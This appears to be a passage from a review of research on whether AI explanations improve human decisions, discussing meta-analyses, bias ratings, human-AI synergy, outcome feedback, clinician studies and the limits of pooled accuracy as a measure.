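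The smaller meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues had already found an average of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. In two of its eleven comparisons, the "explanation" was only a confidence score. Haag's later meta-analysis includes eight of its nine articles, so the two results are not independent.

Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74 standard deviations. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would range from about six points worse to seven points better. Someone designing a particular explanation for a particular task therefore learns little from the average.

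Haag's results varied less, with an I² of 50%. After he removed the five most influential results, the average was 0.10 and I² fell to 15%. He concludes that a few experimental conditions account for most of the variation. But removing extreme results usually makes the rest look more alike, and the five may include cases where explanations did help or harm people.

### Study quality and type of explanation

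Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were that researchers didn't report how they had assigned participants to groups, and that they excluded some participants after assigning them. He rated 17 of the 33 experiments as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk. The table gives the effect of adding explanations to an AI's answers.

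| Experiments | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The weaker experiments reported larger benefits, and the difference among the three risk groups is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Leaving out the four high-risk experiments lowers the average to 0.07, which falls just short of significance. The interval for the better experiments includes 0.09, so they don't prove that explanations have no effect on accuracy. But the top of that interval, 0.14, corresponds to a gain of less than two points of accuracy.

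Feature attribution is the only type of explanation with a significant effect on its own. This is a poor reason to prefer it, because the three intervals overlap widely and a test found no significant difference among the types (p = 0.49). Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, so the same type could help with one task and hinder another. This is plausible, but he can't test it with his data because he didn't rate how well each explanation suited its task.

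Publication bias could also distort the results. If journals prefer positive results, they will publish small experiments that happened to show large benefits and reject similar ones that showed no benefit. Published small experiments will then tend to show larger effects than big ones. Haag looked for this pattern and didn't find it.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone, using 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). It did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, although this figure may be too high because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign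 of publication bias in their main result, the loss relative to the better of the two, and they point out that a preference for positive results would have hidden such a loss.

Results did not differ significantly between experiments where the AI came with an explanation and experiments where it didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should therefore pay less attention to explanations. Their result agrees with Haag's but is weaker evidence for this, because the experiments they compared may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI. Haag mostly compared groups within the same experiment.

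The type of participant made no significant difference either. This seems to conflict with the evidence that skill protects professionals from wrong advice, but a label such as "doctor" or "crowd worker" is a poor measure of how good someone is at the task in the experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

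They illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI alone was wrong on 27 of every 100 photographs, and people working with the AI were wrong on only 10. People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. In the hotel review task, they may have corrected none. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But part of the pattern may arise simply because people who are much less accurate than an AI usually lose accuracy when they overrule it.

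### Outcome feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations depends on other features of an experiment, but they had too few studies to test this. A later re-analysis of their 370 effects looked at one of these features, whether participants received outcome feedback. In experiments with explanations but no feedback, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval included zero.

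Such a difference would make sense, because feedback can teach users which explanations tend to accompany errors. Suppose a skin classifier's heat maps highlight a ruler mainly when the diagnosis is wrong. A user who learns the right diagnosis after each case can notice this pattern and be suspicious the next time a ruler is highlighted. Without feedback, she might never discover the pattern, even after seeing a hundred heat maps.

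There is little evidence that explanations help produce synergy when people also get feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback during the main task, and only four of those tested explanations. Three tasks used by Bansal and colleagues supplied 36 of the 98 effects from experiments with feedback. People and the AI were about equally accurate in those tasks, which probably made synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Explanations also did no better than a confidence score there, so they can't account for much of the synergy.

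The re-analysis can't show that feedback makes explanations useful, because none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. It also used averages over whole experiments, and only three of the ten papers with feedback reported how people's performance changed as they worked through more cases. An experiment that varied both explanations and feedback, and counted the errors people caught early and late in the task, would be much more informative.

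### Experiments with clinicians

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of 45 studies, each with at least 30 decision-makers. It describes the research without pooling the effects. Thirteen of the studies tested whether explanations improved performance. Performance was better with explanations in five, unchanged in six and worse in two.

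Counting studies this way is cruder than a meta-analysis because it gives a study of 30 doctors as much weight as one of 400, and a small study may miss a real effect. The review also includes some of the experiments already described, such as the one on acute respiratory failure, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

The more detailed results are mixed. In two studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice. In three, explanations made clinicians perform worse when the AI was wrong. Another two found that clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice. A supervisor would want that effect, but the clinicians may still have followed the advice.

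Researchers studied expertise more than any other factor, in 34 of the 45 studies, but they defined it in different ways. Some used years of experience and others used level of training, so the same doctor could be an expert in one study and a non-expert in another. AI help improved experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. These counts cover AI help in general, not explanations specifically. Non-experts may also gain more just because they have more room to improve.

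Only a few studies examined how expertise and explanations interact. In one, experts benefited from explanations when the AI reported low certainty, while non-experts did not. We would expect this if experts can use an explanation to check a doubtful answer, but the result comes from a single study. In two other studies, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice.

None of the 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so they can't be used to test the idea about outcome feedback. Only two took place in real clinical settings.

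### Error detection in the pooled results

Pooled accuracy can hide a fall in error detection. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and explanations raise people's average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which is Haag's average effect if the standard deviation is 10 points. If people accept right answers at the same rate as before, their error detection rate rises by 4.5 points. If they accept right answers at a rate 5 points higher, their error detection rate falls by 15.5 points. A meta-analysis of accuracy would show the same small benefit in both cases.

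Two of the experiments that Haag included show how comparing only accuracy can miss differences in how people rely on an AI. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups in either experiment. But in a lending experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, people who saw counterfactual outcomes tended to follow the AI's predictions, especially when these were wrong. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews by Reingold and colleagues, people relied less on wrong predictions when highlights showed evidence against the AI's answer as well as for it.

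Researchers can't pool error detection rates unless enough experiments report them. Thirteen of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed separated their results by whether the AI was right, but only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 experiments they could use among 729 search results. They excluded many of the others for reasons unrelated to what was measured, but excluded some because they measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. The 22 experiments don't share a standard measure of appropriate reliance.

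Vaccaro and colleagues also note that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy, if the person prevents rare but very harmful errors. They recommend performance measures that account for how serious each kind of error is.

The pooled results don't establish who benefits from explanations either. Haag describes only one of the 27 articles as having a medical sample. He couldn't test whether participants' knowledge of AI mattered, because most experiments didn't report it in a usable form.

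These reviews also contain little evidence about modern language models. Haag compared three kinds of explanation, none of which were written rationales or reasoning traces. Vaccaro and colleagues stopped their search in mid-2023 and found that most experiments with generative AI lacked the measurements they needed. Only three of the 45 medical studies used language models. The averages therefore mostly describe older systems that sort cases into categories, with explanations such as highlighted words or similar examples.

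Two newer experiments suggest that written explanations can have the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which would take someone from 70% to 73% accuracy. But their effect on how often people followed the AI was not significantly different for right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that they helped people tell the two apart. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied more on the AI when given explanations, but their accuracy stayed about the same. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, a change that an average of accuracy scores would miss.
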